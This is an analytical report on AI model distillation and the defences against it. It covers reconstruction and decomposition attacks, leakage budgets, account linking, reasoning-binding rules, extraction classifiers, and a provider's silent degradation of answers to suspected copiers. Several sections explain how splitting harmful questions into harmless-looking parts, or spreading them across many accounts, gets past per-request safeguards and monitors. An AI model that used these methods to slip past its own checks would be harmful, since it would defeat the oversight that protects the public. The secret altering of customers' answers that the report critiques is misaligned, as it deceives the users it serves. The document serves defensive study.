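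CNAS nevertheless thinks the gains are substantial, mainly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep investing in something that didn't work. Their continued investment is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but only weak evidence that the gains are substantial. If operators pay with stolen cards and use other people's keys, as Anthropic alleges, the data costs them little, and a small improvement would justify the effort. CNAS also cites an Epoch AI study in which distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on specific benchmarks, and remarks by Chinese researchers about their industry's reliance on shortcuts.

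Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This would be the most relevant evidence available, because Anthropic can train student models on Claude's outputs under controlled conditions. But the company doesn't report the scores, the number of examples or the size of the student model, so readers can't judge whether a model as strong as the ones Alibaba or DeepSeek started from would gain as much.

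Smaller published experiments have had mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, student models seemed to benefit from a stronger teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tested financial reasoning, with a leading Chinese model as the teacher and an American base model as the student. The distilled student improved, but a version trained on its own outputs reached the same score. Yu and colleagues work for a company that sells specialised models, and results from one field may not apply to others. Their result still shows why distillation should be compared with the copier's best alternative rather than with leaving the model untrained.

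A student model may also learn its teacher's abilities without its restrictions. Yu and colleagues found that the Chinese teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave far more censored answers on subjects sensitive in China than on matched questions, but that students trained on its financial reasoning didn't learn to censor in the same way. By the same logic, a student trained on Claude's programming probably wouldn't learn Claude's refusals. The US companies and agencies describe this as one of the dangers of copying.

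Reinforcement learning makes the credit even harder to divide. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at each training problem and learns from those that succeed. If it solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If imitating a teacher beforehand raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Imitation helped Javaheri and colleagues' small mathematics models in much the same way.

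When two stages help each other like this, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed. If a model scores 40 at the start, 45 after reinforcement learning alone, 50 after distillation alone and 70 after both, then distillation added 10 points if counted first and 25 if counted last. When the teacher also grades the student's attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, the reinforcement learning is partly the teacher's work. It could therefore be true both that most of a company's computing went into its own reinforcement learning and that its model wouldn't have performed as well without Claude.

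None of this shows that anyone has reconstructed a restricted capability. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The campaigns it described targeted models that anyone in a supported country could buy access to. But Anthropic reports that models distilled from its own can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. If that holds for models of this size, a provider trying to protect those subjects would have to both refuse questions about them and limit how much ordinary reasoning one operator can collect across all the accounts and resellers it uses.

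## Bounding what many separate queries reveal together

Neither refusing dangerous questions nor capping each account limits how much one operator can learn from all the answers that get through. A provider could also set a leakage budget, which caps the information its answers may collectively reveal about something withheld. Most of the theory behind such budgets comes from work on databases, whose owners want to publish facts about groups of people without exposing any individual.

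### Why two harmless answers can expose one person

Suppose a hospital database answers only questions about large groups. One account asks how many patients have diabetes and gets 412. Another asks how many patients born on any day other than 3 May 1961 have diabetes and gets 411. Anyone who has both answers and knows that only one patient was born on that day can infer that this patient has diabetes. Neither answer reveals this alone, so a reviewer who read them separately would approve both.

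The database could check each question against earlier ones and refuse any that would complete such a pair. But if it refuses only when the difference would expose a patient who has diabetes, the refusal itself exposes that patient. Checking every combination also becomes unmanageable as the history grows. If the two questions come from accounts that the hospital doesn't know are linked, neither account's history contains the pair.

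### How rough counts can rebuild a database

*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that blurring the answers to queries fails to protect privacy unless the blurring is heavy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the argument with a simple model. Each of n people has a secret that is either yes or no. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people in a group have a yes. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%.

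Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers to within the permitted error, αn. That list can be wrong about at most 4αn people. For example, take 100 people and errors of up to 5. A list that was wrong about 21 people would be wrong in the same direction about at least 11 of them. Say these 11 all have a yes and the list marks them no. The attacker asked about that exact group, whose true count is 11, so the answer was at least 6. The list implies a count of 0, which differs from the answer by more than 5, so the attacker would have rejected it. Errors of up to 5% of n therefore still let the attacker recover at least 80% of the secrets.

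For 100 people this takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, or about 10³⁰, which nobody could ask. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, and an ordinary computer can solve for the secrets. But the errors have to be well below √n. In a database of a million people, √n is 1,000, so the answers have to be accurate to well within 0.1%. But Cohen and colleagues cite later work in which an efficient attack succeeds even if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong.

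Errors larger than √n don't guarantee safety either. A database could answer every question from a random half of its records. Its errors would be around √n or somewhat larger. No attacker could recover the unused half, but the answers could still expose everyone in the half it used.

These results don't depend on who asks, so a million accounts that ask one question each and pool their answers learn as much as one account that asks a million. In the standard textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth use the name Fundamental Law of Information Recovery for the general lesson that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. In 2018 the US Census Bureau demonstrated a large reconstruction attack, which led it to change how it protected data from the 2020 census. Sceptics object that such attacks need a huge number of published statistics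 and leave the attacker unsure which records are right. According to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, both objections are too optimistic in light of recent research.

The extraction of token weights from OpenAI's Ada model used a similar principle, because each token score, like each count here, is a weighted sum of hidden numbers. A model's written answers are not weighted sums of this kind, so the √n threshold doesn't apply to them.

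### A privacy budget and fifty accounts

Dinur and Nissim's work led to differential privacy, which limits how much any output may depend on one person's record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, continued that line of research by matching the random noise in an answer to how far one record could shift it. Gaboardi, in *Differential Privacy*, gives the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every set O of possible outputs,

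Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O].

Gaboardi's version also allows a small extra probability, δ, on the right.

When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. An observer who thought it equally likely that a patient did or didn't have diabetes can become at most 52.5% sure after one answer. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the database can meet this limit by adding random noise to the count. The noise's probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit further from zero, and its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 patients.

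If two answers have independent noise, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio for both is therefore at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the ε values add up. Lecture slides from Boston University give this as the reason we can treat privacy as a budget. OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy tools, describes a filter that subtracts each answer's ε from the remaining budget and rejects a query if too little is left.

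If the filter gives each account a budget of 0.1, fifty colluding accounts have a combined budget of 5, and the bound on the ratio grows from 1.1 to e⁵, or about 148. The observer who started at 50% could then reach 99.3%. To hold the group to 0.1 in total, each account's budget would have to fall to 0.002, which would raise the typical noise on a count from 14 patients to about 700.

Adding up the privacy loss from each query can overstate the total. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gives the exact rate at which privacy degrades over a series of queries, including queries that depend on earlier answers. If a small chance that the guarantee fails is acceptable, the total loss can grow more slowly than the sum. For the fifty accounts, a standard formula with a one-in-a-million chance of failure gives a total of about 4.2 instead of 5, which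 lowers the ceiling from 148 to about 70. The reduction is larger with thousands of accounts, but the ceiling is then too high to protect anyone.

### Fresh noise and kept noise

How much the fifty accounts reveal together depends on how the database draws its noise. If it draws fresh noise for each answer, the errors are independent, and averaging n answers to the same question divides the typical error by √n. If it gives every account the same noisy answer to a question, averaging doesn't reduce the error. The table shows the typical error of the average, in patients, when each answer has an ε of 0.1.

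| Accounts asking the same question | Fresh noise | Kept noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 14.1 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 25,000 | 0.09 | 14.1 |

To learn one patient's status from a count, an attacker who knows everyone else's has to detect a difference of 1. With fresh noise, an attacker using fifty accounts would be right only about 60% of the time, so the theoretical ceiling of 148 greatly overstates the danger from this particular attack. The attacker would be right about 84% of the time with eight hundred accounts, and almost always with the nearly 25,000 that Anthropic linked to Alibaba.

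Unlike a budget, kept noise works without the database knowing which accounts are linked, because the noise depends on the question and not on who asks it. Its weakness is that an attacker can ask for the same fact in many ways. For example, they can ask for the number of diabetic men and the number of diabetic women, then for the number of diabetics over 40 and the number aged 40 or under. Each pair adds up to the same total with different noise, so the attacker can again reduce the noise by averaging. Diffix, a family of commercial database systems, kept its noise fixed in a similar way, and some members of the Cohen et al. team still reconstructed data from it. With a language model, users can reword a request almost endlessly, and it is difficult to judge whether two requests ask for the same thing.

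### Leakage from a language model

Differential privacy protects a person's record, whereas an AI provider may want to protect the answer to a dangerous question. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025; first released in 2024) develops a similar theory for that case.

In one study, a weaker model gained more forbidden knowledge from a guarded model by asking separate, harmless-looking questions than by trying to provoke a forbidden answer. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can combine models to do harmful tasks that each model alone refuses or fails to do. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that splitting harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts is effective, and harder to detect than trying to trick a model into answering a forbidden question.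 These studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions or AI graders, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how much it would help with a real project.

Glukhov and colleagues measure what they call impermissible information leakage. If the adversary gives the forbidden answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage in bits is

p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀).

The factor p₁ makes the measure depend on how confident the adversary ends up. A rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 2.85 bits of leakage, but a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.03, although both are ninefold.

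Suppose the forbidden answer is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and the reply to each of ten questions rules out half of those that remain. One reply alone leaks 0.002 bits, five together leak 0.16, nine leak 4.5, and all ten leak 10. A reviewer who judged each reply as if the adversary had seen none of the others would find only a trivial leak of 0.002 bits in each.

### A bound over k answers

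Glukhov and colleagues therefore set the limit on a whole set of answers. A defence meets their (k, ε) limit if no adversary in a specified group can choose k questions that make the expected leakage exceed ε. Here ε is an amount of information, unlike the ε in differential privacy. They calculate the expected leakage by averaging over the possible replies and adding up the leakage for every forbidden answer. Mutual information would also count what the adversary learns about permissible answers, which the provider doesn't mind revealing.

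Testing every set of questions is hopeless, since even 1,000 possible questions give about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Glukhov and colleagues instead start from a defence that limits each single answer to ε. Let S be the answer the adversary wants, Yⱼ the jth question and reply, and I_F an information measure that counts only forbidden values of S. Their Theorem 5.3 states that the expected leakage over k answers is at most

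kε + I_F(Y₂; Y₁|S) + I_F(Y₃; Y₁,Y₂|S) + … + I_F(Yₖ; Y₁,…,Yₖ₋₁|S).

The theorem assumes that the defence is non-adaptive, meaning it handles each question without regard to earlier ones. This assumption is realistic when an operator opens a new session or account for each question.

The terms after kε measure how much the replies depend on one another once S is fixed, and they can be larger than kε. For the secret digit split into two shares, kε is zero, but the digit and one share together determine the other. If every digit is forbidden, this dependence supplies the full 3.32 bits. Glukhov and colleagues say the extra terms vanish when the replies are independent given S, or when each is a fixed function of S, which would leave a total of at most kε.

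But the proof has a gap, and kε can be too low. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and only A is forbidden. One reply states whether the answer is C, and another whether it is B. With probability 2/3 the first reply rules out C, which raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/2. The first reply's expected leakage is 2/3 × 1/2 × log₂ 1.5, or 0.195 bits, and the second leaks the same amount. Both are fixed functions of the answer, so the theorem caps the pair at 0.39 bits. But with probability 1/3 the two replies together leave only A, so their combined expected leakage is 1/3 × log₂ 3, or 0.53 bits.

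The last step of the proof needs a sum over all possible answers, but the leakage measure counts only forbidden ones. The argument does work with ordinary mutual information. A provider could get a valid bound by using that measure instead, but it would also count harmless learning as a leak.

Even a valid bound of this kind limits only the average leakage across the outcomes the adversary considers possible. A run of replies that all happen to point towards the forbidden answer can leak much more.

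### Random refusals and their cost

One way to limit each answer is randomised response, a technique survey researchers use to protect respondents. In Glukhov and colleagues' version, the provider returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns safe text, such as an empty reply. They set t to ε/L, where L is the largest expected leakage any single answer could cause. If L is 2 bits and ε is 0.1 bits, t is 5%. The refusals reveal nothing because they are random, but an honest user whose requests are handled this way keeps only 5% of the model's usefulness.

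Repeating a question undoes much of the protection. If the provider makes a fresh random choice for each request, with a 5% chance of answering, fifty accounts that ask the same question have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting the answer at least once. This is consistent with the theorem, because its limit for fifty replies is 5 bits and the answer contains only 2. To keep fifty replies within 0.1 bits in total, the provider would have to answer only one request in a thousand. If it made one random choice per question and reused it, the chance would stay at 5% for any number of accounts, but rewording the question would prompt a new random choice.

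Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every defence that limits leakage in this way, random or not, limits what some honest users can learn. Let U be the answer an honest user wants. A reply can tell the user no more about U than it tells them about the forbidden question, plus whatever they could still learn about U once they knew the forbidden answer. The first part is at most ε plus information about permissible answers, and the second is at most H(U|S), the uncertainty about U that remains when S is known. So

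information gained about U ≤ ε + H(U|S) + information about permissible answers to S.

Suppose an honest user needs 10 bits, and 8 of them follow from the forbidden answer, so H(U|S) is 2 bits. With ε at 0.1, one reply can give the user at most 2.1 bits, apart from anything it reveals about permissible answers. If the user's question is unrelated to the forbidden one, H(U|S) is the full 10 bits and the bound doesn't restrict them. The unavoidable losses fall on people such as vaccine researchers and security engineers, whose work overlaps with what the provider wants to withhold. The theorem limits what they can learn but doesn't estimate how much they would lose in practice.

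### Counting questions from unlinked accounts

These bounds all depend on k, the number of answers one adversary holds. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a minimum for k. If each answer reveals I bits about the target, an attacker who wants an error rate of e needs at least log₂(1/e)/I queries. At 0.01 bits per answer, an error rate of 1% takes at least 664 queries, or only about 13 from each of fifty accounts. In tests on seven language models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the models returned only their answers, and fewer when they also returned token scores.

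A provider that sets k for each account therefore places no limit on what one person can learn by using many accounts. Brown and colleagues' proposed defence has the same weakness, since it assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's questions to one stable identity. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, though this costs money and may look suspicious.

A more cautious provider could treat everyone's questions as if one person had asked them. Statistical agencies can do roughly this because they choose what to publish and give everyone the same tables, so readers gain nothing by colluding. An AI provider keeps answering new questions, and its customers would soon use up a shared budget. If a million relevant requests a day had to share 5 bits, each could leak only 0.000005 bits. With L at 2 bits, randomised response would then answer one request in 400,000.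 The provider's only other way to find k is to work out which accounts belong together, and the theorems don't show how to do that.

Even a perfect count would cover only one provider. An operator who buys from two providers with the same leakage budget can use both budgets, and neither provider sees the total.

### What the adversary already knows

Differential privacy doesn't require guessing what an observer knows, because it limits how much a result can multiply whatever odds the observer started with. But the guarantee covers only what including a person's data reveals. If a colleague knows that Maria earns exactly twice the national average, combining that with the published average reveals her salary, whether or not she took part in the survey.

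Glukhov and colleagues' measure depends on prior knowledge, through p₀. For a novice facing 1,024 candidates, an answer that rules out half of them leaks 0.002 bits. For an expert who has already narrowed the list to two, the same kind of answer leaks one bit, 512 times as much. A provider that sets its limit for experts therefore has to censor far more than it would for novices alone. If it leaves experts out of the group of adversaries, the guarantee doesn't cover them. That might be a reasonable choice if experts need the least help, but an account that asks only one question may belong to an operator who got the other answers elsewhere. The operator's prior knowledge includes everything they have learned from other accounts, other providers and textbooks.

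Nobody can write down such a prior in full, but a provider could try to predict which answers become dangerous when combined with what is already widely known. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) tested a version of this task, in which a system has to recognise when releasing an item would make a protected fact easier to infer. Existing techniques gave some protection, but a system's ability to draw inferences didn't seem to be a good predictor of its ability to prevent them. A provider therefore can't assume that a model good at combining clues will also be good at identifying which ones to withhold.

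## Applying limits across accounts and platforms

A leakage budget works only if the provider can count all of one operator's queries, but operators spread their queries over many accounts. AI companies try to count them by working out which accounts belong to the same operator. They have also built defences that don't need this count, such as making a model's hidden reasoning unusable outside the account and conversation that produced it. Most of the evidence on how well these defences work comes from the companies themselves.

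### Finding accounts that belong together

Accounts used by one operator often resemble one another. According to Anthropic, the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign against Claude shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

Providers can also link accounts that send similar requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but someone trying to copy the model might send tens of thousands of variations through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. If 300 accounts each send 50 versions, they send 15,000 in total, even though no single account looks unusual.

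In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour had uncovered links between apparently unrelated activity. Companies can't easily tell how many colluding accounts these methods miss, because those accounts look like ordinary customers.

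Brown and colleagues tested whether judging a user's whole history works better than judging single requests. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that guarded models refuse and had a model split them into harmless-looking parts. A detector then tried to distinguish these from parts of questions that models answer freely. The score was the chance that the detector would rate a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

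Meta's Llama Guard classifier scored 0.60 on single requests, or 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Brown and colleagues then saved up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a classifier judge them together. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The benefit seems to depend on how well a model can work out what separate requests have in common.

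False alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic. Brown and colleagues also simulated the users, building each history by drawing requests at random from their harmful and harmless sets. Real customers ask about far more subjects, so the score of 0.86 is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a provider's actual traffic.

### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

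Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest accounts when copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 serve copiers, and its detector flags 90% of the copiers' accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 copiers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would serve copiers, so banning them all would ban about eleven honest accounts for each copier's account.

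A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first detector uses what people ask, and an equally accurate one uses how they pay. The two would both flag 810 of the copiers' accounts but only about 100 honest ones, so 89% of the accounts flagged twice would be the copiers'.

Innocent behavior often sets off several signals at once. Students on a university course might use accounts paid for with one card, connect through one network and send nearly identical prompts for the same assignment. Because the signals can all be wrong for the same reason, a second one adds much less evidence than the calculation suggests. This is a good reason to use flags to start a review or slow an account down, and to require stronger evidence for a ban.

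### Tying reasoning to its conversation and account

With each new request to Claude's API, the customer's program resends the earlier messages along with Claude's encrypted reasoning, which is held in records called thinking blocks. Programs could once change the earlier messages before resending them. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains that distillation campaigns commonly did this to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning.

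The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it. If anything differs, the request fails. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, and Claude then answers without that earlier reasoning.

On some models, a separate rule lets only the account that produced a thinking block, or a linked account, use it. If any other account sends the block, the API ignores it and answers the rest of the request. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for copiers to move their collected conversations to new accounts after a ban.

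| Model | Accounts that must leave earlier context unchanged | Reasoning tied to its account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Those opened since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Those opened since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The rules cover its own API and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the meaning of "account" varies. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, defines an account as an organisation on Anthropic's API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a project on the Claude service that Google manages. Accounts within one parent organisation are linked automatically. On several models, the API can ignore reasoning from an account that is no longer in good standing.

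If a provider fails to notice that two accounts belong to one operator, a rate limit gives that operator twice the allowance, whereas the account rule still prevents the two accounts from using each other's reasoning. The provider can treat all accounts as unrelated by default, and if it wrongly separates an honest firm's accounts, the firm gets a slower answer and uses some extra tokens. But the rule protects only hidden reasoning. Copiers can still pool ordinary answers from any number of accounts and write substitute reasoning to go with them.

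Honest developers also have reasons to edit conversations. An agent that works for hours can fill the model's space for text, so many programs replace the early part of the conversation with a summary (called compaction). Other developers insert reminders into the conversation, or add and remove tools partway through a task. Any of these changes can now cause errors.

Anthropic thinks the most common reason customers need to change their programs is probably that the programs do their own compaction. It offers its own compaction service and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both still in beta. Developers who have the API drop the thinking blocks may pay for significantly more output, so Anthropic recommends this only as a temporary measure. People who use Claude Code, Claude Cowork or Claude.ai don't have to do anything, so the extra work falls on outside developers,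 some of whom compete with those Anthropic products.

OpenAI has a similar rule. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API ties hidden reasoning to the messages before it and drops the reasoning if someone edits any of them. OpenAI also checks whether the instructions its models send to outside tools contain leaked reasoning. These changes accompanied the sharp fall in successful extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal tests. But OpenAI describes its approach as a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, so it is unclear how much tying reasoning to its context contributed to the fall.

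Encryption also creates a problem for customers who need records. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna (2026) found that the session logs on his computer contained a 600-character signature where he expected Claude's reasoning. A company can log what its agent received, wrote and did, but McCanna warns that it can't produce the actual reasoning from those files if an auditor asks for it.

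### Blocking, slowing and charging repeated attempts

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said its new defences had reduced "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by around 90 to 99%, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This figure covers hidden reasoning. It doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, or how good their student models are.

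The reasoning is a sensible thing to protect first. The financial journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic found a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a software engineering test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Anthropic protects the traces partly with the rules described above and partly with a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract them, and it tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying. On 24 September it resumed charging for blocked requests, but only for those blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

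Charging for blocked requests makes the classifier more effective. At the old success rate of 54% in OpenAI's tests, a copier needs about two attempts on average for one success. At the new rate of 0.2%, a copier needs 500. If each attempt costs 10 cents and blocked requests are free, one success costs 10 cents at either rate. If the copier pays for every attempt, one success costs about 19 cents at the old rate and $50 at the new one. This doesn't apply to operators who pay with stolen cards, as Anthropic alleges some do, so the tighter limits matter more for them.

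Fast bans also work where a daily cap does not. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. An account sending 860 exchanges a day, the peak rate in Alibaba's campaign, would send about 72 in two hours. Collecting 28.8 million exchanges would then take about 400,000 accounts instead of the 25,000 that Anthropic reported. Anthropic hasn't said how long a typical account lasts, so this is an estimate of what consistently fast bans could do.

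The 90 to 99% figure is uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic measured it alone and calls the evidence early. It published the figure six weeks after the rule on editing conversations began to apply to new accounts, so copiers had had little time to respond. The company can also count only the extraction it detects, so the total may have fallen by less. Suppose it detected 100 units of extraction before the change and between 1 and 10 afterwards, and missed another 20 units both before and after. Detected extraction would have fallen by 90 to 99%, but the total would have fallen from 120 units to between 21 and 30, which is still a large drop of 75 to 83%.

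The classifier's false-positive rate is under 0.1%, which 许 reports is close to the standard of Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But agents make many requests. If a task takes 50 exchanges and each has a 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, about 5% of tasks will be blocked at least once. False alarms probably won't be spread evenly across users, either. A developer who often asks Claude to explain its earlier decisions is more likely to set off the classifier than someone who asks for recipes, and then has to pay for the blocked requests.

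Anthropic also says it has turned away a meaningful amount of revenue, covering trillions of tokens. If the average price were $5 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $5 million. Lambert's highest estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February was 0.4 trillion tokens, so the company has apparently refused several times as much traffic as those campaigns obtained. Anthropic admits that doing nothing would be easier, since distillers are paying customers and defences cost money. Its willingness to lose the income is some evidence that it considers the threat serious, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping its models' abilities out of rivals' models.

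### Altering answers without telling the customer

The joint advisory recommends going further by subtly changing the answers suspected distillers receive, so the data is worth less to them. An operator who gets an error message knows to try something else, but may keep paying for slightly worse answers.

However, the changes must be large enough to harm a student model but small enough for the copier to miss. The agencies report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Javaheri and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can undo most of the harm from one such method.

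An honest customer flagged by mistake is worse off than the copier, because the customer has no reason to run those checks. With the first detector in the example above, eleven of every twelve accounts that received altered answers would belong to honest customers. These customers may put a subtly worse program into use, whereas if their requests had been refused, they could have complained or used another model.

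The same problem affects research. Academics who measure a model's abilities or look for safety problems often send thousands of similar, structured prompts, much as someone trying to copy the model would. If a provider secretly degraded the answers, the researchers would publish wrong results about the model.

In June, Anthropic announced a measure of this kind for Claude Fable 5, to be applied without telling users. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the measure would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing models. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate suggests that few customers would notice,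 but it doesn't show how many of those affected would be building a rival model.

Visible restrictions seem better in most cases because users know when a weaker model has answered in place of Fable, so they have a chance of finding a mistake. If providers alter answers secretly, they should do so only for accounts that strong evidence links to a copier. But a provider with such evidence could ban those accounts instead, so secret alteration would be useful mainly for wasting an operator's time and money.

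### Sharing signals between companies

An operator who splits requests between cloud providers can stay below every provider's threshold. Suppose three providers each investigate any customer who uses more than 5 million tokens a day. An operator who uses 2 million with each provider uses 6 million in total, and no one investigates. The providers would have to compare customers to notice the total.

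The advisory recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that connect customers to many models. Some of this already happens. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

A payment identifier, a network address and a rough count would often be enough to connect two accounts, so companies don't need to exchange conversations. Cryptographers have also developed private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. This protects customers who appear on only one list, but a match doesn't show whether the customer has done anything wrong.

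Companies that share information about customers can spread mistakes as well as evidence. If one company wrongly flags a customer and four others accept its judgement, that customer loses access to all five. Companies may also mistake a repeated flag for independent confirmation. If two companies suspect a customer because of the same shared payment card, they have only one piece of evidence. Sharing the underlying facts and their sources avoids this better than sharing verdicts.

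The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) lists common methods of distillation, such as asking a model to criticise reasoning, grade answers or generate training data. It points out that each method also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. A teacher who asks a model to explain how it marked an essay is making much the same request as someone trying to copy its grading skill. The list helps companies describe what they see in the same terms, but they still have to work out the purpose of a request from other evidence.

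Antitrust law is another difficulty because these companies compete with one another. If they jointly refused service to a firm that was building a rival model, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. They face less legal risk if they share technical evidence of fraud and each decides for itself how to treat the customer. But this becomes hard to distinguish from a joint refusal if every company predictably acts on every warning.

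Without some cooperation, a strong defence at one company may mainly send copiers elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to adopt similar protections. Before the current campaigns, Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that sells detection tools, told IT Brew (2025) that people banned by one AI provider were moving to others. Zhipu similarly switched from Fable to less guarded models.

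This also affects how to read Anthropic's results. Suppose a copier used to extract 100 units of reasoning from Claude and now gets 5 from Claude and 60 from another company's model. Anthropic would correctly report a 95% fall, but the copier's total would have fallen by only 35%. The loss could be greater if the other model were weaker than Claude, and smaller if it were just as good.

### Identity checks and staged access

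Many of these defences would work better if accounts were harder to open. Brown and colleagues cite rules that require banks in the United States to identify their customers, and AI providers could identify theirs too. They could also give new customers lower limits and fewer features until they have a record of ordinary use.

Suppose a verified identity cost an operator $100. Then 25,000 accounts would cost $2.5 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions that CNAS gives for a realistic training run. If fast bans meant the operator needed 400,000 accounts, the cost would be $40 million. Identity checks are therefore much more useful with quick detection than alone, and they deter a small operator more than a large company.

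Providers already stage access in some cases. Anthropic applied its rule on edited conversations to new accounts first and offers Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

Those are also the customers who have the least money and most need discounted or unusual access. A student may have no institution to vouch for them, and a security researcher's legitimate work can look like an attack. Strict checks would push some of them towards downloadable models, which have no provider to monitor their use. The Frontier Model Forum says that defences should not impede legitimate research and development, but each added form, fee and false alarm impedes that work slightly.

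Monitoring customers across sessions also raises a privacy objection, because the provider has to keep records of what they ask. Customers of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can't opt out of the 30-day retention period unless Anthropic expressly authorises it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A law firm or hospital that promises not to leave client data with outside companies may be unable to use the strongest models. Verifying customers' identities makes the stored data more sensitive, because a leak would connect their questions with their legal names.

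The objection that these limits hinder competition is harder to answer. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to develop competing models, so its defences protect its market position as well as public safety. A company that identifies its customers, watches how they use its models and can restrict them without notice has a great deal of power over smaller firms that depend on it. The safety concern can still be valid, since a copied model may well lack the original's safeguards, but customers and regulators have reason to want an outside check on who gets restricted and why.

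The case for identity checks is strongest for large-scale access to powerful models, such as heavy automated use. A person who asks a few hundred questions a month poses little risk of copying a model, so checking their passport would achieve almost nothing. A provider could leave such accounts alone, verify customers before raising their limits, and offer researchers a way to qualify that doesn't depend on belonging to a large institution. An independent auditor could test the false-positive rate on a sample of real traffic and hear appeals from customers who believe a provider has linked or blocked their accounts by mistake.
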